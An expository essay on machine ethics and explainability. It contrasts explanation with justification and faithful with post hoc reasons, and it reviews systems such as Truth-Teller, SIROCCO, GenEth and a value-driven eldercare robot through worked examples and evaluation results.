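# Giving reasons with automated ethical decisions: trust, accountability and audit

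## What a moral verdict leaves out

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to build systems that make moral judgements or at least keep their behaviour within moral limits. *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* (Speith, 2024) describes it as a search for constraints on behaviour precise enough to program. The verdict from such a system may be a label of right or wrong, a score, or a place in a ranking of alternatives. Many systems give only the verdict, while others add reasons, which may not be the ones that produced it. A neighbouring field, machine explainability, works on making systems understandable to the people who use them or live with the results.

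A hypothetical care robot works in the home of an elderly woman with a heart condition. It detects that she has missed two doses of her medicine, and its screen shows only a ranking, with "warn the patient" first and "call the doctor" second. The robot then warns her.

The patient cannot tell from this how worried to be. The call to the doctor may have come second because two missed doses are harmless, because she once asked for privacy or because the phone line was down, and she would want to react differently in each case. She cannot challenge the decision either, because she has not been told the reasons for it. Her doctor changed the dose last week and cannot find out whether the ranking takes the change into account, or whether one more missed dose would reverse the ranking. He needs a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this action rather than that one?" An inspector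 who arrives after the woman has collapsed can see that the robot ranked a warning above a call, but cannot tell whether the software worked as its makers intended. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show that even experts can struggle to understand what a complex system is doing. They argue that questions of accountability often depend on telling deliberate misconduct from genuine malfunction, but the robot's ranking would look the same in either case.

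Suppose engineers inspect the robot's program and find that it subtracts points from any action that involves a phone call, because the company that runs the robot pays for each call. That finding is an explanation, which is an account of how or why a system came to its output. It is true and helps to predict the next ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking was right. A justification is an account of why the action was right or acceptable, by the norms and values it upheld. One justification here is that the woman is of sound mind, two missed doses are not yet dangerous, and she has a right to hear about her own health before anyone else does.

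Next, the company adds a speech module that composes a sentence after each ranking. Today's sentence is "You have a right to decide about your own treatment." This is an example of stated reasons, the reasons a system presents with its verdict, whether or not they produced it. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons name what produced the output. Here it is zero, because the phone charge alone determined the ranking. Faithfulness is a matter of degree because several factors can influence one ranking. If the program had also given points for consulting the patient, the sentence would have been partly faithful but still misleading, because it left out the phone charge. Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, lists fidelity, a closely related quality, among the criteria for a good explanation.

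The sentence is also post hoc, meaning that a separate process composed it after the program made its decision. Post hoc reasons can be true. For example, a speech module with access to the program's point scores could report them correctly. But the reasons aren't guaranteed to match how the program decided, so anyone who relies on them needs to check them independently.

### Two senses of "reason"

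The word "reason" has two senses, and much confusion about machines that "give reasons" comes from mixing them up. A causal reason is whatever brought an action about, as the phone charge caused the robot to put the warning first. A normative reason, as philosophers call it, is something that counts in the action's favour, such as the woman's right to know.

A system can have either without the other. The phone charge caused the ranking but carries no moral weight on the patient's side. If the doctor was on leave that day and nobody would have picked up the phone, that would count in favour of warning the woman directly, but it would have played no part in the ranking because the robot had no information about it.

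Checking a causal explanation of the ranking takes different work from checking a moral justification for it. To find out what caused the ranking, an engineer can delete the phone charge and run the program again; if "call the doctor" moves to the top, the charge was decisive. No such experiment can show that the woman's right to know outweighs the risk to her heart. That takes moral argument, because the robot's makers presumably want it both to respect her wishes and to protect her from harm, and here the two conflict. Each is a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the situation. A justification has to name the duty that prevailed and explain why it outweighed the other in this case.

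A good stated reason does not show that the system behind it works well. The woman in the care robot example may miss five doses next month and be in real danger. The phone charge will still push the doctor down the ranking, and the speech module will still produce its sentence about her right to decide.

### The explicit ethical agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds of ethical agent, a classification that still shapes what researchers expect of a moral machine and that he restates in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design, such as a cash machine that has to pay out the right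 amount. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor advises researchers to aim for explicit agents, which are sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. A care robot that weighed the patient's right to know against the danger to her heart would be an explicit agent, while one that only counted phone charges would be only an impact agent.

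Readers of Moor disagree about whether an explicit agent must also justify its choices. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, take his classification to require it. They also give their own reason, which is that people tolerate a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation but are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and cannot explain why. Moor's wording in 2007 is looser. He mentions giving justifications when he describes full agents, and a summary on Robohub, a robotics website, also attributes this ability to full agents.

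Moor does discuss justification when he asks how anyone could test an explicit agent. An examiner could compare the robot's decisions with human judgements, or ask it for justifications and assess those. Moor prefers the second method because people disagree about which decisions are right. He thinks a robot would establish its competence in an area if its justifications there were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. The test is weak because it relies on persuasiveness. The care robot's speech module might do well on it without having influenced any ranking.

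### Why good behaviour does not settle trust

Baum and colleagues argue that even a machine whose behaviour was morally as good as possible would need to give reasons, because its information is limited. Their example is a hospital robot that serves up to three patients and has to recharge its battery. Requests reach the robot without a priority, because patients who could set one would be tempted to mark everything urgent, so the robot has to rely on probabilities. A call may be for a glass of water or for a resuscitation, and the robot can either answer it or go and charge.

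One way to program the choice is to maximise expected utility. The program multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Baum and colleagues describe a robot in a room with a patient who needs resuscitation. The robot has enough power to help but not to reach the charger afterwards. If further emergencies are likely enough, leaving the patient and going to recharge has the higher expected utility. Some ethicists might defend that choice, but Baum and colleagues reply that people who saw the robot turn round and leave would not come to trust it. They conclude that explicit moral principles should constrain the calculation. In their example, the robot must answer a high-priority request, but a low-priority one has to wait if serving it would leave the robot stranded.

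But these principles refer to the real priority of a request, which the robot does not have. It can follow sound principles on sound probabilities and still do the wrong thing in the case at hand. Baum and colleagues propose that the robot go through every case that might be the true one and build an argument from each principle that applies there. The arguments for an action then add up to its score:

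score of an action = sum of (probability of the case × importance of the principle) + expected utility of the action

The sum covers every case and principle that permits the action, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. In a made-up example, there is a 10% chance that a request is for resuscitation and a 90% chance that it is for water, and the battery is too low for a return trip. The principle about emergencies has an importance of 100, and the principle about getting stranded has an importance of 5. Answering gets 0.1 × 100 = 10 and charging gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Adding expected utilities of 2 and 6 brings the totals to 12 and 10.5, so the robot answers and runs out of battery in the corridor, even though the request was probably for water.

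A nurse who finds the robot sees only that it stranded itself over a glass of water. If she can also see the stored arguments, she can repeat the calculation and judge whether a one-in-ten chance that a patient was dying justified the risk. Baum and colleagues consider it important that their approach lets a person reach the same result independently of the robot. Because the arguments determined the decision, reasons that report them accurately are faithful. The researchers concede that when the deciding component is opaque, someone might still reconstruct the arguments afterwards but would risk producing rationalisations that miss the true reasons, and they leave that problem open.

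The approach gives up strong guarantees, as the paper acknowledges. If the chance of an emergency is small enough, the robot will go and charge, and somebody may die. The paper accepts this for many settings but calls for absolute rules for autonomous weapons. Its claim that the robot's behaviour will always be justifiable is less convincing. The stored arguments show that an importance of 100 was weighed against one of 5, but not that those were the right numbers. The framework is also only a proposal, and one question it leaves for later is how to turn the stored arguments into explanations that people can use.

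Baum and colleagues want warranted trust, which tracks how reliable the system is. A system can also produce trust without becoming more reliable. The care robot's sentence about the patient's rights might well make her trust it more without improving its rankings. One useful sign that trust is warranted is that the system's reasons sometimes lower it. If the robot showed the doctor that its ranking rested on the old dose, he would rightly discount the ranking. According to Speith, calibrating people's acceptance of machines is one of the central motivations for research on explainability, and calibration has to be able to lower acceptance as well as raise it.

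### Defending a broken rule

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, considers how agents explain breaking a rule. In one example, a man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and even drives on the pavement, while taking care not to hit anyone. He later explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger and that this came before traffic laws and politeness. Langley wants artificial agents to be able to defend themselves in the same way when asked.

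Langley distinguishes three abilities. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows its society's norms as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. Langley's hypothesis is that a system with the first two abilities will have the third without any additional mechanism, and he proposes to test this in settings such as driving simulators. His definition ties justification to whatever norms a society has. An agent that followed an unjust norm and cited it accurately would meet the definition, but anyone who rejected the norm would still not consider the action justified.

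Langley is strict about post hoc reasons. He counts something as an explanation only if it gives genuine insight into why the agent acted, which rules out agents that run on opaque policies learned from large amounts of data. Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, take the opposite view. They start from theories in moral psychology according to which people mostly act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards. A legal system can accept this because it examines whether the act and the reasons offered for it meet its standards. Benzmüller and Lomfeld would treat machines the same way. An opaque system decides, and a separate component looks for reasons that comply with an explicit set of moral and legal rules. If it finds them, how the opaque system reached its decision matters much less.

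The two sides want reasons for different purposes. Benzmüller and Lomfeld have a point if the question is whether an act was permissible, since the woman's right to know justifies the warning whatever the phone charge did. Langley is right about predicting the next act or finding a fault, for which the speech module is worthless. They disagree less if the separate component can also block any action for which it finds no acceptable reason, and Benzmüller and Lomfeld do intend it to control the system as well as justify what the system does. The reasons then help determine what the machine does, but they still don't explain why the opaque part proposed that action.

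### Who answers, and with what evidence

Someone is accountable when they must explain and defend conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The care robot can hardly be accountable in this sense. Moor suggests that people could hold a robot causally responsible and repair it, but repairing a machine does not hold anyone accountable. The operator, the manufacturer or the doctor must answer instead. Engineers call a person who receives the system's output and makes the final decision a human in the loop. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues base an argument for reason-giving AI on what happens when that person and the system disagree.

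A decision is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct and assess how it was made. Dennis and Fisher describe several ways to audit a decision, from inspecting the design documents to reconstructing the decision with an "ethical black box", a recorder modelled on those in aircraft. According to Langley, an agent has to store the options it considered and its grounds for choosing while it is still deciding. Auditability can exist without accountability. For example, a robot may keep perfect logs that no authority has the power to demand. The reverse also happens, as when a care company has to answer to a regulator for a robot that recorded only its rankings, and its director can apologise or pay a fine but cannot say what went wrong.

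Three questions apply to any system that passes moral verdicts, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is whether the system gives reasons, which its output will show. The second is whether those reasons produced the decision. To find out, somebody has to look inside the system, or change its inputs and see what happens to the verdict. The third is whether the reasons justify the decision, which remains a moral question even when the records are complete.

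## Truth-Teller and SIROCCO: programs that gave reasons and no verdict

In the 1990s Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, two AI researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, began writing programs that produce moral reasons but no verdict. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. SIROCCO takes a problem in engineering ethics and finds relevant past decisions and passages from a professional code. McLaren explains in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006) that both use case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program handles a new problem by comparing it with earlier ones.

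Ethicists have their own version of this method, called casuistry. Medical ethicists had recently revived it when McLaren and Ashley described their first program in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995). They started from a procedure by the ethicist Carson Strong. A person with a moral problem lists the principles and duties that apply, the possible actions, and the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ. For each action, the person then finds a paradigm, a real or imagined case in which that action would be justifiable. Finally, the person decides which paradigm the problem most resembles. Truth-Teller performs only the kind of comparison needed for this last step.

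### Victor and Terry

One of the paper's examples pairs a lawyer with a baseball coach. Victor, a young lawyer who runs his own practice, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry coaches a children's team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. He must decide whether to ignore it.

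Truth-Teller's input for each case is a network, rather than the story itself. The network records who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else would be affected, how these people are related, and which reasons support each action. Victor's network contains four reasons for telling the client. The client has a right to information about what he is buying and a right to know that his lawyer is inexperienced, disclosure might prevent some future harm to him, and it would earn Victor goodwill. The two reasons for silence are money and professional status. Terry's reasons for telling the league are to set the children an example of honesty and to be fair to the other teams, while the reasons for staying silent are to keep a competitive advantage and to spare Sammie distress.

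The program first aligns the two sets of reasons. Few match exactly, so it uses a hierarchy with four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The client's right to know about Victor's inexperience and Terry's reason to enforce the rules both fall under fairness, so the program links them. Setting an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks that reason as a difference.

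Next it attaches qualifiers to the reasons. A lawyer and a client have a relationship of high trust and duty, while Terry's relationship with the players on other teams gets only an average rating for both. The two fairness reasons are otherwise level. Each has an ethical principle behind it, each benefits someone other than the person deciding, and neither involves grave consequences. The program then applies this rule:

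Reason X is stronger than reason Y if X is more critical, or if X ranks higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none.

Victor's fairness reason counts as stronger because it ranks higher on trust and duty. The rule leaves many other pairs unranked. For example, if Victor wanted to disclose his inexperience only to protect his own reputation, his reason would still rank higher on trust and duty but lower on altruism, so neither reason would count as stronger.

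In the third phase, which McLaren and Ashley call marshaling, the program sorts the pair into one of five types of comparison and selects the points to emphasise. In the fourth phase, it turns these points into English. The text on Victor and Terry begins with the reasons the two men share, then gives reasons for thinking each has the stronger case for honesty. It lists the client's trust as a point for Victor. The points for Terry are the example set for the children, the probably small competitive advantage at stake, and the fact that his reasons for honesty are all principled and altruistic, whereas Victor's include goodwill for himself.

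Truth-Teller produces a different kind of text when it compares Victor's case with Josh's. Josh meets a man whom he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer who has killed two of his three ex-wives. The man asks where the third ex-wife, Josh's neighbour, lives. The text opens with the danger to her life and describes the two dilemmas as difficult to compare. It then lists Victor's much less critical reasons, without arguing about which man has the better case for telling the truth.

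These texts are faithful to the comparison because the program composes them from the same links and qualifiers it used to compare the cases. The sentence about the client's trust appears because the trust rating made Victor's reason stronger. But Truth-Teller compares cases, whereas the doctor in the care robot example needed a comparison of actions. It compares the support for honesty in Victor's case with that in Terry's, but it does not weigh the client's right to know against Victor's income, so a reader could accept every sentence and still not know whether either man should tell the truth.

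### How five ethicists graded the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade the program's texts as they would grade short answers by undergraduates, ignoring clumsy wording. The first experiment used 20 texts on randomly selected pairs of cases. The researchers mixed in two texts written by people, one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The graders knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which or how many. In the second experiment, the graders gave one set of grades to five texts that compared Victor's case with five others. All grades were on a scale of 1 to 10.

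| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

One of the human texts had the highest average on every scale, at 9, 8.8 and 8.8. The averages for the other work out at 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts beat it on all three. McLaren and Ashley conclude that the program makes mostly reasonable comparisons, though not as good as those of humans. They concede that two human texts are too few for a proper comparison and that the people and the program wrote about different pairs. They attribute the higher scores in the second experiment at least partly to graders seeing more easily how the program adapts when one case stays fixed. That is plausible, but the texts were also different, and the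 graders scored them as a set.

The paper's acknowledgements list Carson Strong, whose procedure for comparing cases had inspired the research, among the five ethicists who served as graders. He might well have been sympathetic to the program's approach, but he might also have been quick to notice where it fell short of his procedure.

In written comments, several graders objected that the program never explores "what if?" questions and treats its assumptions as fixed. In Victor's case, for instance, the network contains only two actions, telling the client and keeping silent. A human adviser would probably ask whether Victor could bring in an experienced colleague, but Truth-Teller's output can only cover alternatives already in its input. Graders also questioned some abstract matches, such as the one between professional status and financial gain under "producing benefit".

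### What a principle means in practice

SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes) deals with a harder problem, how to apply an abstract principle to a particular set of facts. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States has a code of ethics and a review board that publishes opinions on cases. Under the code, engineers must put public safety first, but it would be very hard to write out in advance everything that counts as endangering the public, or how much an engineer must do about it.

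In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) distinguishes two ways to define a principle. An intensional definition states conditions from which anyone could deduce whether the principle applies, while an extensional definition gives instances of the principle. McLaren considers it difficult, if not impossible, to define ethical principles intensionally, but he observes that experts define them extensionally whenever they explain a decision by linking a principle to particular facts. He calls this operationalising the principle.

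In an invented case, an engineer inspects a block of flats for its owner and notices dangerous wiring. The owner tells her to keep the report confidential, and she says nothing to the authorities. The board finds that she broke the rule on public safety, and it cites three facts: she knew about the danger, people were living in the building, and nobody else was going to act. The decision makes the rule more specific by showing that confidentiality did not excuse silence where those three facts were present. A second decision, about an empty building, might show that the rule requires less when nobody is at risk. After many such decisions, an engineer has a fairly good idea of what "safety first" requires, even though no one has defined it.

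McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, arrived at this idea after studying hundreds of opinions in professional ethics. They built SIROCCO to use the links that the experts had drawn. A user describes the facts of a new case in a restricted language designed for engineering ethics. The program then searches its decided cases in two stages. It first finds likely candidates, then looks among them for cases whose facts are related to each other in a similar way, a comparison called structural mapping. A case about a bridge may therefore match one about wiring if, in both, an engineer learned of a danger, told the client and was then ordered to keep quiet. The program gives the user a list of provisions of the code and past cases that may be relevant.

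The board cites provisions and precedents when it decides a case, so researchers can test this by giving SIROCCO the facts and checking how many of those citations it finds. McLaren (2003) ran two such comparisons. The first was an ablation experiment, which removes part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. SIROCCO did better with information about how experts had linked principles to facts than without it. In the second, SIROCCO outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases but lacked this information. The ablation is stronger evidence that the information helps, because the two versions differed only in whether they had it.

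These experiments show that the links help predict what the board will cite. They don't show that the board cited everything relevant, and they can't show that it decided well. If the board had been too lenient with employers for decades, SIROCCO would retrieve lenient precedents and score highly for it.

A search for the closest precedent returns a case even when no stored case is close. McLaren and Ashley (2001), in *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows*, therefore added three rules for deciding whether the best matches are similar enough to justify any advice. Their experiments showed that the rules can improve the program's advice overall. This gives users slightly more reason to trust the program, since it no longer presents a poor match as if it were as reliable as a good one.

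### Why relevant precedents do not settle the case

A second engineer might find cracks in a car park when her contract forbids her to discuss the building. SIROCCO might return four relevant items: the rule on public safety, a rule on clients' confidential information, the wiring case, and another case in which the board excused an engineer's silence because the danger was remote. Which precedent she should follow depends on how dangerous the cracks are and how much risk the board's rule tolerates. The code puts safety first, but she can apply that ranking only after deciding that the cracks are a safety matter.

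Judges have the same difficulty. Stevens (2016) explains in *Reasoning By Precedent* that common-law judges must generally follow a precedent that is relevantly similar to the new case, but that important differences can justify another decision. She says the main problem for theories that base precedent on analogy is showing that past cases constrain judges, who might otherwise decide by their own moral commitments. To solve it, she treats a precedent as an argument that the judge has to evaluate. The argument combines an analogy between the two cases with a rule that like cases get the same decision. On this account, SIROCCO supplies material for the argument, and someone still has to judge whether the analogy holds.

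A recent successor, ProEthica, reduces much of the other work by using large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to extract the elements of a case from ordinary text. Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, present it as building on McLaren's approach. In their example, a case from the engineers' review board about the use of AI in engineering, the system extracted more than 130 elements, including roles, obligations and actions. It identified a tension between efficiency and competence, along with five alternatives that the engineer had not pursued, such as hiring a specialist. It also offered 23 similar precedents for comparison. The user had to check the results at each stage, and in this example edited five definitions and corrected one causal chain.

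Rauch and Weber want to help ethics committees determine whether professionals acted ethically. In their example, however, the input to ProEthica already contained the board's analysis and conclusions, so the example doesn't show how a committee would get from a list of tensions to its own decision. In *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, Rauch (2026) later found that the system's retrieval was better than a text-similarity method at recovering the precedents boards had cited. Evaluators with engineering training also judged ProEthica's analyses helpful. Neither result shows whether committees that use the system reach better decisions.

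### McLaren's case for leaving the verdict to people

McLaren thinks that the person who faces a moral decision is obliged to make it, however capable the program. He also doubts that ethics can be computed without distortion. In a later version of his overview, *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), he points out that abstract principles are hard to apply by formal deduction and that philosophers do not agree on the best ethical theory. Any theory a programmer chose would need simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. The beliefs that people bring to moral decisions are varied, poorly understood and often connected with religion.

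The difficulty of deduction is a weak reason for withholding verdicts. Strong's procedure reaches a decision without deduction, because the person follows the nearest paradigm. Other researchers have since had programs learn a principle from decided cases, and in 1995 McLaren and Ashley themselves planned to build a fuller model of this kind. Disagreement among philosophers is a better reason. To choose between silence and disclosure for Victor, a program would need a number for how much his client's right to know counts against his income. Whoever supplied that number would have settled the moral question for Victor, perhaps without his noticing.

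Truth-Teller already makes some choices of this sort. Its rule for comparing reasons ranks critical consequences above everything else and altruistic reasons above selfish ones. Both rankings are moral assumptions that affect which arguments the user reads, though few people would object to either in most cases. SIROCCO's selection of precedents can influence an engineer in a similar way. If it leaves out the wiring case, she may never consider that confidentiality has limits.

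The argument from obligation fits with accountability. If Victor keeps quiet and his client loses money, he has to answer for it and cannot claim that the program told him to. A human in the loop who receives a recommendation can approve it without much thought, but Victor has to make up his own mind. He still gets considerations he might have missed, and the engineer with the car park gets precedents she can look up and cite to her employer.

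Both programs require extra work from people. Someone has to describe the case in the program's terms, which involves deciding which facts matter morally, and then the user has to weigh the results. An experienced professional may be able to do both. A beginner, who needs the help most, may find four relevant considerations as hard to resolve as the original problem, and chatbots that list considerations without deciding can leave their users in the same position. McLaren and Ashley's experiments don't show whether the extra work leads to better decisions, because they measured the quality of the comparisons and the accuracy of the retrieval, not what people did with the results.

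## An eldercare robot that ranks actions and was later made to explain them

McLaren withheld verdicts partly because somebody would have to decide how much each moral consideration counts. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, leave that decision to ethicists. The ethicists judge pairs of actions in cases they agree about, and a program called GenEth learns a general principle from their judgements. A robot then uses the principle to rank its possible actions and performs the highest-ranked one.

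In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) defend this reliance on agreement. They think that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. This only partly answers McLaren's worry about disagreement among philosophers. Two ethicists with opposed theories may both want a robot to remind a patient about her medicine, but a robot that looks after someone for months will also meet situations that the ethicists were never asked about.

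### From MedEthEx to GenEth

The project's website, Machine Ethics, lists Jeremy, from 2004, as its earliest program. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes Jeremy as a utilitarian program that chose the action with the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. Because utilitarianism sometimes conflicts with moral intuition, Jeremy's developers built another program around several prima facie duties, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross. They wanted practical results as well as theory. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) gives preventing harm by increasingly autonomous machines as the first reason for trying to compute ethics.

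MedEthEx, which followed in 2006, advised health-care workers on one type of dilemma, using the duties in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The program learned from decided cases which duty should prevail when duties conflict. A related program, EthEl, applied the same method to reminding an elderly patient to take medicine.

Accounts differ on how these programs combined the duties. According to Dyoub and colleagues, MedEthEx and EthEl gave each duty a weight and chose the action with the largest weighted sum. But Anderson and Anderson report that they had proved in 2006 that such weights cannot capture how duties interact. With fixed weights, a point of autonomy always offsets the same number of points of harm, whereas an ethicist may want that number to depend on what else is at stake. GenEth therefore learns a set of conditions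 instead of weights.

### How GenEth learns from pairs of actions

GenEth learns the relation "this action is ethically preferable to that one" from examples and counterexamples. It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules that cover all the examples and none of the counterexamples. Dyoub and colleagues consider this method well suited to machine ethics because it needs few examples and produces rules that people can read and correct.

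Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the method on a car that can take over from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicists want the car to leave the driver alone. The two options score the same on preventing a collision and on staying in lane. Leaving the driver alone scores 1 on respect for the driver's autonomy, and taking over scores −1. The difference of 2 is the example, and the reverse, −2, is the counterexample. GenEth begins with a rule that accepts any difference and raises the minimum difference until the rule excludes the counterexample. A minimum of −1 on autonomy is enough here.

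The next driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing in the way, and the ethicists want the car to take over. Taking over gains 2 points on staying in lane and loses 2 on autonomy. The existing rule wrongly rejects this comparison and wrongly accepts its reverse. GenEth tightens the rule and adds an alternative, giving the principle two clauses. An action is now preferable if it is at most one point worse on staying in lane and at most one point worse on autonomy, or if it is at least one point better on staying in lane.

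GenEth also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicists judge them differently, either one judgement is wrong or the scores omit something. The ethicists must then name another morally relevant feature or use a finer scale. This makes the method useful to ethicists even without a robot, because they have to say what distinguishes two cases they want to treat differently.

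After six driving cases, the principle has five clauses and fits all six cases, which is a modest achievement. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian and the car could steer back into the lane. One clause favours any action that is at least a point better on staying in lane, and another favours any action at least a point better on preventing imminent harm to people. The principle therefore supports each option over the other and gives no basis for choosing to spare the pedestrian. Anderson and Anderson do not discuss this case, but they acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything and expect further ones to refine the principle. An ethicist who spotted the problem could enter the pedestrian case, and GenEth would have to adjust the clause on lanes.

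To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the system's, and on each question a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system. But GenEth had learned from 60% of the cases in the test, and one of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person's answers, 95 of 112 matched, or about 85%. The test compared only verdicts, although Moor had recommended assessing a machine's justifications.

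### Six options after a refusal

The Andersons and Vincent Berenz, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, built the method into an eldercare robot, a kind of machine they call a value-driven agent. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents a simulated version and a physical one. The robot works from ten yes-or-no facts about its situation, such as whether the battery is low or the patient has refused medicine. A decision tree, a branching series of questions about these facts, scores each possible action on each of seven duties. The robot then compares the actions in pairs and sorts them by the principle.

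Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2014 that a system of this type could find the clauses behind a choice and use them to explain it. But Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) state in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* that the existing robot could not explain its actions, because its knowledge was informal and partly implicit in the machinery. Beishui Liao, a logician at Zhejiang University, worked with the Andersons on a formal version from which explanations could be drawn.

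In their main example, it is time for the patient's medicine, the robot has given a reminder, and the patient has refused. The battery is full. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient again and fetch the medicine, or engage the patient in some interaction. It can also warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer straight away, or return to the position where it waits for tasks ("seek task"). The decision tree produces these scores:

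| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximise good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

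A score of 1 means that the action satisfies the duty to some degree, and 2 means that it does so to a high degree. Negative scores mean that the action violates the duty. A positive score for minimising harm therefore means that the action protects the patient.

The robot's principle has ten clauses, u1 to u10. Each clause sets a minimum for the difference between two actions on each of seven duties, and a negative minimum allows an action to be worse by up to that amount. An action is preferable to another if the differences meet every minimum in at least one clause. If each action is preferable to the other under some clause, they count as tied.

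To compare warning with charging, the robot subtracts charging's scores from warning's, duty by duty from the top of the table down:

warn − charge = (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0)

u7 = (−1, −4, 1, −2, −4, −4, 0)

Each number in the upper row is at least as large as the number below it, so warning is preferable under u7. An action is preferable under u7 if it is at least one point better on harm, no worse at preventing immobility, at most one point worse on commitments and at most two points worse on good. It may be worse by any amount on readiness, non-interaction and autonomy. Warning is two points better than charging on harm and one point worse on both readiness and autonomy. The robot's reason is that protecting the patient from harm outweighs being slightly less prepared and putting some pressure on the patient's freedom to decide.

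No clause supports charging over warning. Charging is two points worse on harm, and only u1 and u2 allow a difference that large. Both also require a gain in preventing immobility that charging does not offer. Comparing the other pairs in the same way gives the full order: warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind.

Liao and colleagues word the reason a little differently, comparing the harm that warning prevents with the readiness that charging maintains. Their wording leaves out charging's own score of −1 on harm, which accounts for half of warning's two-point lead. A doctor who read their sentence would not learn that the robot scored charging as harmful to the patient.

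### From a ranking to a set of arguments

Liao and colleagues add a layer based on formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a set of arguments and records which arguments attack which. They use assumption-based argumentation, in which every argument rests on assumptions that may turn out to be unacceptable. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions.

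The simplest arguments in the example have the form "the moral consequences of warning are acceptable, so the robot should warn". There are four, one for each action that satisfies at least one duty: warn, notify, seek task and charge. Six more arguments come from the principle. In one, the consequences of warning are acceptable and are preferable under u7 to those of charging, so the consequences of charging are not acceptable. This conclusion contradicts the assumption behind the argument for charging, and so attacks that argument. The other five have the same form. Warning is preferable to notifying under u5 and to seeking a task under u7. Notifying is preferable to seeking a task and to charging, both under u7, and seeking a task is preferable to charging under u4.

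The next step is to find a set of arguments that do not attack one another. The set must counterattack every argument that attacks one of its members, and it must include every argument it can defend in this way. Nothing attacks the assumption that the consequences of warning are acceptable, so the argument for warning belongs to the set, along with the three arguments that use warning against the other actions. One of those three defeats the argument for charging, which has no counterattack.

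Notifying and seeking a task also rank above charging, but the arguments for this depend on two assumptions, that the consequences of notifying are acceptable and that those of seeking a task are. The arguments from warning defeat both. The explanation for not charging therefore mentions only warning, the action the robot chose, which is the right comparison for a patient who asks "why did you warn me rather than charge your battery?"

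A patient might be more likely to ask why the robot did not remind them again. The paper's definition does not cover this question. It explains a rejected action by showing what defeated the argument for it, and there was never an argument for reminding. The table still contains an answer, since another reminder would violate four duties and satisfy none. Liao and colleagues leave explanation through dialogue to future work.

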